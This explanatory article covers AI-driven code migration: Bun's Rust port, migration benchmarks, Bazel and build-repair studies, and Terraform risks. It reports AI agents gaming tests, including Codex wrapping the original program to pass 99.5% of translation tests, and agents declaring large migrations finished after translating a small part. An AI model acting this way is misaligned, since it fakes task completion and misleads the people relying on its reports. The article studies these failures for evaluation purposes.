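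The reviewers caught some bugs that would have been hard to find otherwise. In one, the code called a library to close a connection, and Rust immediately freed the connection's memory. The library doesn't close the connection until a moment later, so it still needed that memory. The code compiled and looked reasonable.

### Defects and criticism

Bun's account, from July, lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them, simplified:

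```
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Each line adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the expected position. The Zig program always adds the file. In Rust, the compiler removes the `debug_assert!` line from release builds, including the part that adds the file. As a result, the development build worked, but the release build broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it.

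Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. The agent had set a block size to 64 and left a comment that a later stage would supply the real number, which was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

By the Bun team's count, the port also removed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In one test that builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Claude Code has included the Rust version since June. Willison confirmed this by searching the Claude Code program and finding the names of 563 Rust files.

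Critics focused on Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which marks code where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee that certain memory operations are valid. *AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on a FreeBSD forum, reposts a user's count of 10,428 unsafe blocks in 736 files, about half of the Rust files. By Sumner's count, about 4% of the code is in these blocks, most of which are a single line that handles something from a C or C++ library. That is a lot of unsafe code for a project whose purpose was memory safety, though the compiler did not check memory safety this way anywhere in the Zig version.

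In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion on the programmers' site Lobsters, a commenter suspected that much of this unsafe code was unnecessary and some of it incorrect, but didn't expect it to cause most of the regressions. The commenter disclosed having done paid work for Deno, a competitor of Bun. The commenter also wondered what would become of a project with a million AI-written lines that nobody understood. Copying the old structure partly addresses this worry, because the team can still find its way around the code. The worry would be stronger for a port that redesigned the program.

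In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely suggests that others could repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on an uncertain result.

Few projects have tests like Bun's. Anthropic's guide to migrations with Claude Code (2026) also describes a project without them, an internal tool that Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He also ran the whole migration three times, throwing away the first two results and keeping the improved instructions.

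### Why tests alone can't confirm a migration

Bug-fixing benchmarks such as SWE-bench rely on tests that fail until the agent fixes the bug, but a migration has no such tests. The original program already passes its own tests, so an agent that returns the repository unchanged gets full marks. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the original would pass those too.

Agents sometimes pass the tests without translating the program. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Codex passed 99.5% of the tests on ten translation tasks. On five of them, it had written a thin wrapper in the new language that ran the original program. The researchers then explicitly banned this in the instructions.

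Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, built a benchmark around the problem. It has 20 migrations of real open-source projects: seven to another language, seven to another framework (the library that an application is built around), three to another platform and three to another build system. An agent gets the original project, the tools for both versions and 6 to 30 hours, with no internet access and no human help. Its work then goes through three stages:

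- **Migration audit.** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new code and answers five to ten questions about each task, such as whether any C is left in the build. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. One failed question means a score of zero.
- **Fixed tests.** The researchers ran the original programs on many inputs and recorded what they did, which gave 130,118 checks in total. The new program has to match on every one, and a single mismatch also means zero.
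- **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents get an hour each with both versions and look for any difference in behaviour. An agent's objection counts only if it supplies a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

The score for a run is

score = A × T × (0.4 + 0.6 × s / 6)

where A is 1 if the run passed the audit and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if it passed every fixed test and 0 otherwise, and s is the number of verifying agents that found no difference. The researchers multiply the result by 100.

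For example, one task is to move SQLite, a database of about 358,000 lines, to WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a sandbox. Out of 26 runs, only one passed both the audit and all 2,668 fixed tests. The average score for the task was 2.31, so that one run must have scored 60, which means that two of the six verifiers found nothing:

1 × 1 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/6) = 0.6

In one mode, SQLite creates two helper files. The original deletes both when a user turns the mode off, but the new version left one behind, which was one of the differences the verifiers found. The run would have scored 0 if it had failed any fixed test, and 100 if none of the six verifiers had found a difference.

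### What 28 out of 520 means

Hong and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and effort setting, covering eight models, once on each of 20 tasks. Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every fixed test, and 28 (5.4% of all runs) passed all six verifiers. For 13 of the tasks, no run passed all six.

Claude Opus 5 got the best score, 47.0, at its second-highest effort setting. Five of its 20 runs were fully accepted, which earned 25 points, and six got partial credit, which added the other 22. This was the highest of 26 scores, each based on one attempt per task, so luck probably played some part. Averaged over its five effort settings, Opus 5 scored 32.3. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Bun port, and stronger models have come out since August.

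The scores depend heavily on the rule that a run must pass every fixed test. At its best setting, Opus 5 passed 92.8% of the fixed tests on average, so its 20 runs look very good by that measure but fairly poor under the rule. Across the benchmark, 140 runs passed at least 99% of the tests but not all of them, and 18 runs failed exactly one.

Those 18 cluster on a few checks. Four models rebuilt a web application in React, a popular framework, and passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks. All four failed the same check because the home page's address now ended in `/` instead of `/#/`, which would break people's bookmarks. Five models moved PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library, to a new build system and passed 380 of 381 checks. They failed the remaining one because their package had an empty description, which would have left its public page blank.

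Failures like these would cause trouble in production, as Hong and colleagues argue, but a developer who saw the one failing check could probably fix it in a few minutes or have the agent fix it. A score of zero therefore greatly understates how useful such a run would be to a team that will review the result anyway.

The audit is also strict. Thirty runs passed every fixed test but failed the audit, and Hong and colleagues describe them as having skipped the migration, which is unfair to at least some of them. In one, Claude Opus 5 translated cmark, a program that converts Markdown text, from C to Rust. The Rust version passed all 4,184 tests and seven of the eight audit questions. It failed the other because it copied the C code's manual memory handling step by step in unsafe code, and so gained little of Rust's safety.

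This objection is reasonable, and two human reviewers who used the same questions agreed with the audit on 140 of 156 runs. But Sumner asked for a port that followed the Zig code line by line. Bun's port does use Rust's automatic memory cleanup, and only 4% of it is unsafe, so it might pass this question.

### Build systems and languages

The four kinds of migration had quite different results. Each percentage in this table is the share of the runs remaining at that stage.

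| Kind of migration | Tasks | Passed the audit | Passed every fixed test | Survived all six verifiers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 3 | 81% | 54% | 18% (6 of 34) | 31.4 |
| Platform | 3 | 58% | 38% | 24% (4 of 17) | 17.2 |
| Framework | 7 | 73% | 19% | 56% (14 of 25) | 12.0 |
| Language | 7 | 55% | 12% | 33% (4 of 12) | 5.6 |

Agents did best on build system migrations until the last stage, where they did worst. Hong and colleagues attribute this to how much of the program changes. A new build system leaves the program's own code mostly alone, so the program keeps passing the fixed tests, and the remaining differences are ones the tests don't cover. In a framework or language migration, the agent rewrites the program itself, and most attempts fail the fixed tests and never reach the verifiers.

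That explanation is plausible, but the numbers depend heavily on individual tasks. All six accepted build migrations are of PyCryptodome. Thirteen runs moved Gson, a Java library, from the build system Maven to Gradle and passed every fixed test, but the verifiers found a difference in all thirteen. Only two runs of the third task, moving the encryption library libsodium to CMake, reached the last stage. None of the three tasks involves Bazel. Nine of the 14 accepted framework runs are of one task, a file-upload server of only 803 lines.

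The differences that the verifiers found can be very small. One task is to rewrite go-yaml, which reads YAML files, from Go in Zig. The original recognises `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a date and time, even with a comma instead of the usual point before the fraction of a second, because it passes dates to Go's standard library, which accepts either. A Zig version treated the value as ordinary text. The rule about commas isn't in go-yaml's own code, so an agent translating line by line would have no reason to think of it.

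Zig is much less common in public code than Rust, but this didn't obviously hurt the agents. Four of the 26 runs that moved go-yaml to Zig passed the audit and every fixed test, and one of those also passed the verifiers' checks. None of the 52 runs that moved a program from C or JavaScript to Rust reached the verifiers. The programs differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two languages, but it suggests that matching the original exactly is harder than writing the new language.

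Whether a run is accepted also depends on how strong the verifiers are. Two of the six verifiers used Claude Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half of the 88 submissions. The other four used weaker models and found one in about a quarter. Without the two strong verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 runs instead of 28. As models improve, better verifiers could make the same benchmark harder to pass.

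### Larger programs and agents that stop early

Li and colleagues studied how results change with program size. In their benchmark, agents translate 21 projects, from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator, into another language. Hidden tests run each finished program from outside, and the score is the share of tests passed, which is much more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers tested two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

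| Size of the original | Projects | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

The result for small projects would be nearly perfect if one run that scored zero were excluded. Every agent scored zero on uncrustify, a 162,000-line code formatter.

The agents had four hours for each project, but Claude Code took 38.5 minutes on average and the other three setups took 16 to 22. On large projects they tended to translate the most visible features and then declare the work finished. Codex wrote 1,059 lines of Rust to replace Hugo, a website generator with 122,000 lines of Go. Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of them. So the low scores on large projects reflect stopping early at least as much as a limited ability to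 translate.

A single mistake could also make a nearly finished translation fail most of its tests. One agent's version of tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, failed 96% of the tests because its counts were off by one. Other failures came from differences between languages. Gitleaks, which searches code for leaked passwords, relies on text patterns that Go and Rust interpret slightly differently, and the two setups with GPT-5.2 passed under 6% of its tests.

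### The newest models

*Code Migration* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, covers more recent models. In version 1.0, agents translate 30 command-line programs in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++, each into the other four languages. They also translate ten programs into Java from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The agents work offline, hidden tests check the result, and a separate check gives zero to any solution that wraps the original program. The score is the average share of tests passed.

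Version 1.1 replaced it this autumn with a different harness and revised tests. The scores in Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* are much higher than those for the same models in version 1.0:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 86.88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.65% | 81.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 80.58% |

The models didn't change, so the rise of 13 to 17 points comes from the harness and the tests. The old results suggest that some of the tests were faulty. COBOL programs make up a quarter of the overall score, so each model's COBOL average can be calculated from the published figures. More than a dozen models scored almost exactly 70% on COBOL, including GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which scored 36.9% and 69.8% on the other programs. Models that differ so much elsewhere are unlikely to tie by chance. Three COBOL programs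 that no model could pass would produce this pattern.

The target language made almost no difference in version 1.0. Scores averaged over 79 models ranged from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. All five languages are common, so this doesn't show how models would do with a rare one.

GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 translations between modern languages. Among the models Vals AI compared, only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any of these translations, and it did so on six.

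### Why Bun succeeded when most runs failed

The Bun port might not have been accepted under SWE Refactor Bench either. It passed all of Bun's tests, which correspond to the benchmark's fixed tests, but users then found 19 regressions, much as the benchmark's verifying agents would have. With one attempt and no later fixes, the port would have received partial credit at best. Bun's team had a canary release, a test version that volunteers try first, and fixed faults as people reported them.

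The agents working on Bun could also see the tests, and they spent days running them, reading the failures and fixing the code. In the three benchmarks, agents can't see the tests that decide the score. An agent can compare its version with the original on inputs it thinks of, but it doesn't learn which of 21,769 checks it failed. This difference probably explains a large part of the gap, and it favours teams that have good tests to give their agents.

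Sumner's method also dealt with agents' tendency to stop early. The agents worked from lists of files, then compiler errors, then failing tests, so they didn't decide for themselves when the port was finished. Anthropic's guide recommends counting a file as done if its translation exists on disk, and it warns that agents can be overly cautious about how much work they take on. Li and colleagues gave each agent one instruction to translate everything, and on large projects the agents mostly gave up after translating a small part.

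Bun's migration also involved much more work per line than the language migrations in SWE Refactor Bench. It used up to 64 agents over 11 days and cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. In the benchmark, Opus 5 at its best setting cost about $75 per task. The language migrations there average 17,000 lines, so if they cost about as much as the other tasks, they cost less than half a cent per line. Part of the difference is the price of the model, but Bun clearly got many times more checking per line.

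Bun is one project, and its owner had a strong incentive to publicise a success. Anthropic reports that its developers migrated ten code packages in about a month, but doesn't say how many attempts they abandoned. The benchmark results, by contrast, include every run, whether or not it succeeded.

These results don't show how much each factor contributed. An experiment could separate some of them by giving the agents in SWE Refactor Bench half of the fixed tests, or an engineer who answers questions, and keeping everything else the same. For a team considering a migration, test quality is the easiest of these factors to check in advance. Anthropic's guide suggests running the tests on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken copy, which should fail.

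## Bazel and other build systems

Bazel is the open-source version of the build system that Google uses for its own code. Companies with very large codebases, often in several languages, adopt it because it rebuilds only what has changed and can spread the work over many machines. SWE Refactor Bench has no migrations involving Bazel, and the best-known tests of models on build problems don't cover it either. Most of the evidence on how well models handle Bazel comes from companies that use it or sell services for it.

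### How Bazel works

Programmers divide a Bazel project into packages, which are folders containing a file called BUILD or BUILD.bazel. The file lists targets, the things that Bazel can build. This one describes a C++ program in the folder `app`:

```python
cc_binary(
    name = "report",
    srcs = ["main.cc"],
    deps = ["//lib:dates"],
)
```

The program `report` has its source code in `main.cc` and depends on the target `dates` in the folder `lib`. `cc_binary` is a rule, or recipe for building one kind of output, and it handles the compiler commands. This configuration is declarative, meaning it describes the desired result and leaves the steps to the tool.

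Bazel reads the BUILD files to work out which targets depend on which, then builds each target in a temporary folder. Sourcegraph's *Bazel intro* explains that this folder holds only the inputs that the BUILD file declares, so undeclared files are missing. Bazel also stores the output of each step and reuses it, even on another computer, while the inputs stay the same. Aspect, a company that trains Bazel users, points out that this works only if the list of inputs is complete. Bazel can't detect that a change to an unlisted input makes the stored output out of date.

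### A missing dependency

Suppose an agent adds a date to the report. It includes the header `lib/dates.h` in `main.cc` but forgets the `deps` line. The build stops with a message from the C++ compiler:

```
app/main.cc:1:10: fatal error: lib/dates.h: No such file or directory
```

This is confusing because the file exists in the repository and is missing only from the temporary folder. VirtusLab's *Common Error Messages*, part of the software consultancy's Bazel guide, covers the Java version of this error and recommends adding the dependency to the BUILD file without changing the import in the source code. A model that has mostly seen other build systems could easily try something else, such as copying the header into `app`.

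Adding the `deps` line may lead to a second error:

```
Visibility error:
target '//lib:dates' is not visible from
target '//app:report'
```

Every target has a list of packages that may use it, and by default only its own package may. So the repair belongs in the other BUILD file, the one in `lib`:

```python
cc_library(
    name = "dates",
    srcs = ["dates.cc"],
    hdrs = ["dates.h"],
    visibility = ["//app:__pkg__"],
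)
```

The last line lets only `app` use the target. Setting the visibility to public would also remove the error, but it would open the target to the whole repository. The owners of `lib` may have kept the target private on purpose, which an agent can't tell from the error message.

Some missing dependencies cause no error at first. Bazel's documentation page *Dependencies* gives an example in which package `a` uses `b`, and `b` uses `c`. If someone adds code to `a` that calls `c` directly without declaring the dependency, the build can still succeed because `b` already brings in `c`. If `b` later stops using `c`, `a` breaks even though nobody has changed it. Bazel looks for undeclared dependencies but can't find them all. An agent that stops at the first successful build could leave this fault behind, and a benchmark that checks only whether the build succeeds would count the task as solved.

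People make these mistakes too, and the examples don't show how often models make them.

### Why the knowledge is hard to come by

The five-line BUILD file above no longer works by default. In January, Bazel (2026) announced version 9, which moved the C++ rules out of Bazel itself, so a file that uses them now has to load them first:

```python
load("@rules_cc//cc:defs.bzl", "cc_binary")
```

An older copy of Bazel's own overview has an example without this line, and so do years of public projects.

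Version 9 also removed the old way of bringing in outside libraries, which was to list them in a file called WORKSPACE. Bazel's developers introduced the replacement, Bzlmod, which uses a file called MODULE.bazel, in 2021 and turned the old system off by default in version 8. EngFlow's *Migrating to Bazel Modules (a.k.a. Bzlmod)* (2025) predicted that WORKSPACE files would stay in use for some years, because version 8 still supports them. A model therefore has to find out which version a project uses before it writes anything. Outdated SwiftUI code is a similar problem, but it usually still runs, whereas Bazel 9 rejects the old style. An immediate error is probably easier to deal with for an agent that can run the build.

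Public examples are also scarce, as the GitHub counts showed for Starlark, the language of BUILD files. Bazel suits large companies, which keep most of their code private. Their BUILD files often call in-house macros, which are functions that generate targets. A model can't have learned what a private macro does, so it has to read the definition.

The third difficulty is that the right content of one BUILD file depends on many others. A compiler option that a target sets under `defines` also applies to every target that depends on it, while an option under `copts` applies to that target alone. VirtusLab describes a project for a group of car makers in which the client's first Bazel version passed an important configuration file through `copts`. Every affected target therefore had to mention the file, and a single omission could silently change the compiled program. Correcting this everywhere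 at once would have broken code that relied on the mistake.

An agent with access to the repository can look up much of this. For example, `bazel query "rdeps(//..., //lib:dates)"` lists everything that depends on `dates`, which a careful engineer would also check before changing `dates`.

### any2bazel

EngFlow sells a service that runs Bazel builds on many machines. It also sells help with moving to Bazel, including a six-week launch programme described in its *Accelerated Bazel Migration Toolkit*, so it benefits if migration looks easy. In September 2026 it released any2bazel, a free set of instructions and tools for Claude Code. According to its *Introducing any2bazel*, the engineer who wrote the announcement had expected to spend a week in June finding out that such a tool couldn't work.

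The method relies on the fact that every build system ends up running a series of commands, such as compiling one file with certain options or linking several pieces into a program. EngFlow calls each of these an action. If the old and new systems run equivalent actions on the same files, they should produce equivalent programs, however different their build files look. The migration goes like this:

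1. A program extracts the actions from the old build. CMake spreads this information over several places, so the program has to put it together.
2. Claude writes BUILD files for Bazel, and the program extracts the actions from those as well. Bazel has a command, `aquery`, that lists them.
3. The program removes differences that don't matter. For instance, CMake puts one compiled file at `CMakeFiles/greet.dir/src/greet.cc.o`, and Bazel puts it at `bazel-out/k8-fastbuild/bin/_objs/greet/greet.pic.o`. The program turns both paths into `$(GENDIR)/greet.o`.
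4. It compares the two sets and reports missing actions and options that don't match.
5. Claude makes a small change and runs the comparison again, until there is nothing left to fix.

Chromium's developers had already used a script to compare compiler options when they changed build systems between 2014 and 2016, but people still had to write the new build files. In any2bazel, the model writes them and can tell from the comparison when the work is finished. This removes one of the main problems in migration benchmarks, where agents decided for themselves when to stop. The comparison can also find faults that no test covers. Build migrations were the best category in SWE Refactor Bench, with an average score of 31.4 out of 100, but even they often differed from the original after passing every fixed test.

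EngFlow used Claude to convert four C and C++ libraries (fmt, spdlog, TinyXML2 and zlib) from CMake to Bazel, in a single run each and without further help. The libraries are fairly small, and at least three of them already had Bazel files in the public Bazel Central Registry, so Claude may have seen those files in training. Larger projects, including Dolphin and the code editor VS Code, needed some guidance from people, but EngFlow reports that all of them ended up with working builds.

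The engineers also ran the comparison on Abseil, RE2 and BoringSSL, whose maintainers already kept both CMake and Bazel files. The comparison revealed minor inconsistencies, which suggests that it is strict enough to catch small errors in files that experts wrote.

EngFlow is open about several shortcomings:

- The tool typically puts everything into one top-level BUILD file, which is harder to maintain in a large project. The comparison measures correctness and takes no account of readability.
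- It checks one operating system at a time.
- It checks one combination of optional features at a time. A project with ten features that users can switch on or off has 1,024 combinations.
- It sometimes goes wrong with third-party libraries, which some projects build from source and others take from the system.

The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The comparison also needs a working old build, which doesn't exist when someone adds a new program to a project that already uses Bazel. That is probably the more common job.

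### Reports from large codebases

The Bazel project has a tool for moving from WORKSPACE to Bzlmod with an agent. *Bzlmod Migration Agent Setup*, the tool's instructions as hosted by Pigweed, a Google project for embedded devices, describes a script that asks for a target to migrate. The script then writes a long prompt for the agent and a small program that the agent can use to look up how the old WORKSPACE file defined a library. The user also connects the agent to a server with information from the Bazel Central Registry. The script supplies recent knowledge that the model may lack, and it leaves the review to the user. Bazel presents the tool as a starting point and warns that it won't finish a migration by itself.

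Google's Fuchsia operating system has a similar effort to move from another build system, GN. Fuchsia's *BEADS* lists instructions for agents but no results.

VirtusLab's car project went less well at first. Its engineers were moving older software to Bazel from SCons, another build system. In early attempts, language models changed hundreds of build files at a time, and the results were inconsistent and too large to review properly. A single module could require new or changed BUILD files in up to 700 places, and a module that compiled and passed its own tests could still fail when the engineers linked the whole program. The old code had few tests, so the engineers compared the new compiled files with the old ones bit for bit, and deliberately reproduced some old bugs to make the files match.

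After that, VirtusLab gave the models narrow, repetitive tasks with project-specific context and templates that engineers had already checked, while specialists handled the complicated dependencies. VirtusLab sells this kind of work and doesn't identify the models, so its account is weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do alone. The faster builds it advertises come from Bazel and remote machines, so they aren't evidence of how well the models write build configuration.

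The most detailed report is *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Bloomberg, a financial data company, moved C++ projects in the other direction, from its private build system, CppBuild, to the widely used CMake. No model could have learned CppBuild from public code.

In Bloomberg's pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the relevant facts from each old build file, such as source files, libraries and compiler options, into a form with fixed fields. Ordinary templates, not the model, then generated the CMake files from the form. The pipeline built the project and ran its tests, and if a check failed, the model received the errors and could try again, up to three times. A mistake in a template needed only one fix for all projects. For the most regular group, 1,877 projects, Bloomberg used a conventional program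 instead of a model.

By the end of April 2026 the pipeline had opened 2,039 pull requests. Two months later the code's owners had merged 34.2% of them, rejected 8.1% and made no decision on the other 57.7%. The migrations had no deadline and the old system still worked, so the merge rate reflects the teams' priorities more than the model's performance. The owners also saw only filtered results, because the pipeline produced pull requests for 44% of the projects in one group and 63% in another.

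Bloomberg ran a second campaign at the same time, moving Python programs to a new packaging system. The model, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the changes itself, and many mistakes could appear only after the owners had deployed the program. The owners merged 10.5% of those pull requests and rejected 21.8%. Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the C++ pipeline checking its own work before anyone had to review it. The C++ projects were also more alike, and an engineer helped with the reviews, so the two campaigns aren't directly comparable. But the explanation is consistent with experience at EngFlow and VirtusLab, where models became useful once a program could check their output exactly.

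### Four tests of building software

Researchers have built several benchmarks around build problems. Two of them have names that differ only in one capital letter, so it helps to go by what the models had to do:

- Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, asked agents to compile 148 C and C++ projects from GitHub.
- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?*, which introduces Build-bench, asked models to repair 268 software packages that built on one type of processor and failed on another.
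- Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, collected 1,019 failed builds of Android apps and tested agents on 184 of them. The benchmark is called AndroidBuildBench, and the apps use the build system Gradle.
- Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, included 54 tasks in which agents repaired or wrote build configuration for Java and Go projects.

| Test | Best result | Model |
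|---|---|---|
| Compiling C and C++ projects | 67.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Repairing packages, from x86-64 to ARM | 63.2% of 163 | GPT-5 |
| Repairing packages, from ARM to x86-64 | 29.5% of 105 | GPT-5 |
| Repairing Android builds | 81.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Build tasks in DevOps-Gym | 51.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 |

None of the four is a test of Bazel. Zhang and colleagues list mostly Make, CMake, Autotools and Visual Studio, and DevOps-Gym's tasks use tools such as Maven, Gradle and GoReleaser. All the models in the table date from 2025.

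#### Compiling other people's projects

Zhang and colleagues chose projects at random from those with at least 50 stars, because earlier tests had used famous projects with good documentation. An existing agent succeeded on only about half of these projects, compared with 89% of a set of popular ones. A run counted as a success only if it produced every program file on a list that experts had made by compiling the project themselves. If producing any program file had been enough, the best agent would have scored 85.2%.

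Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 37.2% of the projects when it wrote all the commands in one go. It reached 64.1% when it could see the errors and try again, and 67.6% when a separate step also searched for build instructions. With the search, GPT-4o's score rose from 38.5% to 53.0%, while the score of the open model Qwen3 Coder fell from 57.4% to 34.2%. These agents had to get an existing build to run, which takes different knowledge from writing the build files.

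#### Moving between processors

Most PCs have x86-64 processors, while phones and recent Macs use ARM. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, a model had up to three rounds to repair a package, and an online service tried to build it after each round.

When packages were moved from x86-64 to ARM, GPT-5 repaired more than twice as many as the next best model, GPT-5 mini, which repaired 28.8%. From ARM to x86-64, GPT-5 mini was close behind GPT-5, with 26.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong coding model of the same period, repaired only 9.8% in the first direction and 5.7% in the second. Sonnet may have stopped too early, since it used an average of 6 minutes and 0.3 million tokens per package in the first direction, against 31 minutes and 1.8 million tokens for GPT-5. Some failures also had more to do with the test's tools than with building software. For example, models sometimes changed the source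 code and uploaded it without compressing it again, which the service didn't accept. Sonnet's low figures are therefore poor evidence of what it could have done in a better harness.

#### What specialised tools add

Son and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on tools. They gave the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, different ways to interact with the Android build, with a limit of 30 calls to the model per task:

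| What the agent could use | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Reading and editing files only | 49.2% |
| The same, plus a general shell | 54.3% |
| Shell, plus written advice on running builds | 58.9% |
| Files, plus one tool that runs the standard build | 63.4% |
| Files, plus tools for builds, other Gradle tasks and the Java version | 74.0% |
| The same, plus the shell | 70.7% |

The shell could do everything the special tools did, and the tools returned the same output. Without the limit on calls, the agent reached the 81.4% in the first table with the three tools. GPT-5 mini gained a similar amount, from 41.5% with the shell to 59.6% with the tools.

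Son and colleagues think the model knew which steps were necessary but had trouble carrying them out as shell commands in the right order, and that a short list of relevant tools kept it on task. Even when they replaced the tools' names and descriptions with vague ones, the agent solved 64.9%. Agents in the Brainfuck experiments did much worse without a shell, but they needed it to run programs they had written themselves, whereas three tools cover nearly everything an Android repair requires. A similar set for Bazel might include the build and query commands and a search of the Central Registry, though nobody seems to have tested one this way.

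The Android results are weaker evidence about build files than the benchmark's name suggests. About 60% of the failures were errors in the Java or Kotlin code, such as a missing semicolon, and 25% were errors in the configuration. Seventy-five of the 184 failures came from code that a language model had written for the benchmark.

#### Writing new configuration

DevOps-Gym comes closest to the knowledge that Bazel demands, because some of its tasks require new build files. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 moved only two of eight projects from one build system to another, and solved six of the 18 tasks that involved migrations, releases, plugins or version upgrades. It solved well over half of the others. The harness mattered a great deal, since the same model solved 5.6% of all the build tasks in Aider, 29.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 51.9% in Claude Code. (Tang and colleagues also give Claude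 Code's score as 58.3%. Both figures correspond to 28 solved tasks, out of 54 in one case and 48 in the other, and the paper uses both totals.)

One failed task was to write a release configuration for Caddy, a web server. The agent's file had the right format and covered the required operating systems, but left out three build tags, `nobadger`, `nomysql` and `nopgx`, that exclude certain databases from the program. The instructions asked for build tags without specifying which, and only someone familiar with how Caddy's developers release it would know. The agent therefore failed more from a lack of project knowledge than a lack of skill with the tool. Private Bazel repositories probably contain many such conventions, and an agent can follow them only if somebody has written them down or it finds an example nearby.

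#### How far the results still apply

Current models would probably achieve much higher success rates than these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the test of C and C++ projects, solved less than half of SWE-bench Multilingual, and the newest models solve nearly all of it. Performance on build tasks may not have improved as fast, because the feedback is slower and more of the necessary knowledge is private. Bloomberg's campaigns are more recent, but they didn't involve Bazel.

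A direct test of models on Bazel wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could delete some of the targets from large public Bazel projects and ask agents to restore them. They could then build everything that depends on those targets and use a comparison like any2bazel's to check that the restored files produce the same actions as the originals. They would have to do the same inside a company's private repository to cover the harder and more common case.

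## Terraform and cloud configuration

Terraform changes live servers, networks and permissions, so a mistake in a Terraform file can delete a team's database, while a mistake in a Bazel file usually only causes a failed build. Researchers have tested models on cloud configuration much more than on Bazel, mostly with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the most widely used cloud provider. The most quoted result, that GPT-4 solved about a fifth of a set of Terraform tasks, is old.

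### Configuration, state, plan and apply

Terraform compares what an engineer wants with what exists and works out how to make the two match. The work goes in a cycle:

1. The engineer writes the configuration, a set of files that list the wanted resources, such as servers, databases and permissions.
2. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the real object that belongs to each entry in the configuration.
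3. The command `terraform plan` looks up the recorded objects, compares them with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy.
4. The command `terraform apply` carries out the plan once somebody approves it, and updates the state file.

This configuration describes a small database for a shop:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  identifier                  = "shop"
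  engine                      = "postgres"
  instance_class              = "db.t4g.micro"
  allocated_storage           = 20
  username                    = "app"
  manage_master_user_password = true
  skip_final_snapshot         = true
}
```

Suppose the database has been running for a year and a security scanner reports that its storage is unencrypted. An agent adds one line, `storage_encrypted = true`, which is what most security guides recommend. The next plan, shortened here, looks like this:

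```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS can't encrypt the storage of an existing database in place, so Terraform plans to delete the database and create an empty one with the same name. The line `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which is common in tutorials, means that AWS won't make a last backup. Approving this plan would delete a year of orders. The safe way is to make an encrypted copy of the data and build the new database from the copy.

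An agent that reads only the configuration can't see the danger, because the same line would be correct in a new project, where no database holds data yet. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again, as if nothing existed. `terraform destroy` deletes everything that the state file lists.

### Four levels of being right

A Terraform configuration can be right at one level and wrong at the next:

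| Level | How to check it | A fault that first shows up there |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | `terraform validate`, which checks the files against the arguments that each resource accepts | an invented argument, such as `encrypt_storage` |
| Accepted plan | `terraform plan` | a required value that nobody supplied |
| Successful deployment | `terraform apply` in a real account | a storage bucket name that another AWS customer already uses |
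| Intended and safe | comparison with what the user wanted and with what already exists | a database open to the whole internet |

The encryption edit passes the first three levels because its syntax is valid, Terraform accepts the plan, and the deployment succeeds. Test scores therefore depend heavily on where the evaluators stopped checking.

### GPT-4 and the 19% result

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 458 Terraform tasks for AWS, which took 1,720 hours to write. GPT-4 solved 19.36% of them in one attempt, compared with 86.6% on the stricter version of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 7.99% of the Terraform tasks, and the best open-weight model solved 8.93%.

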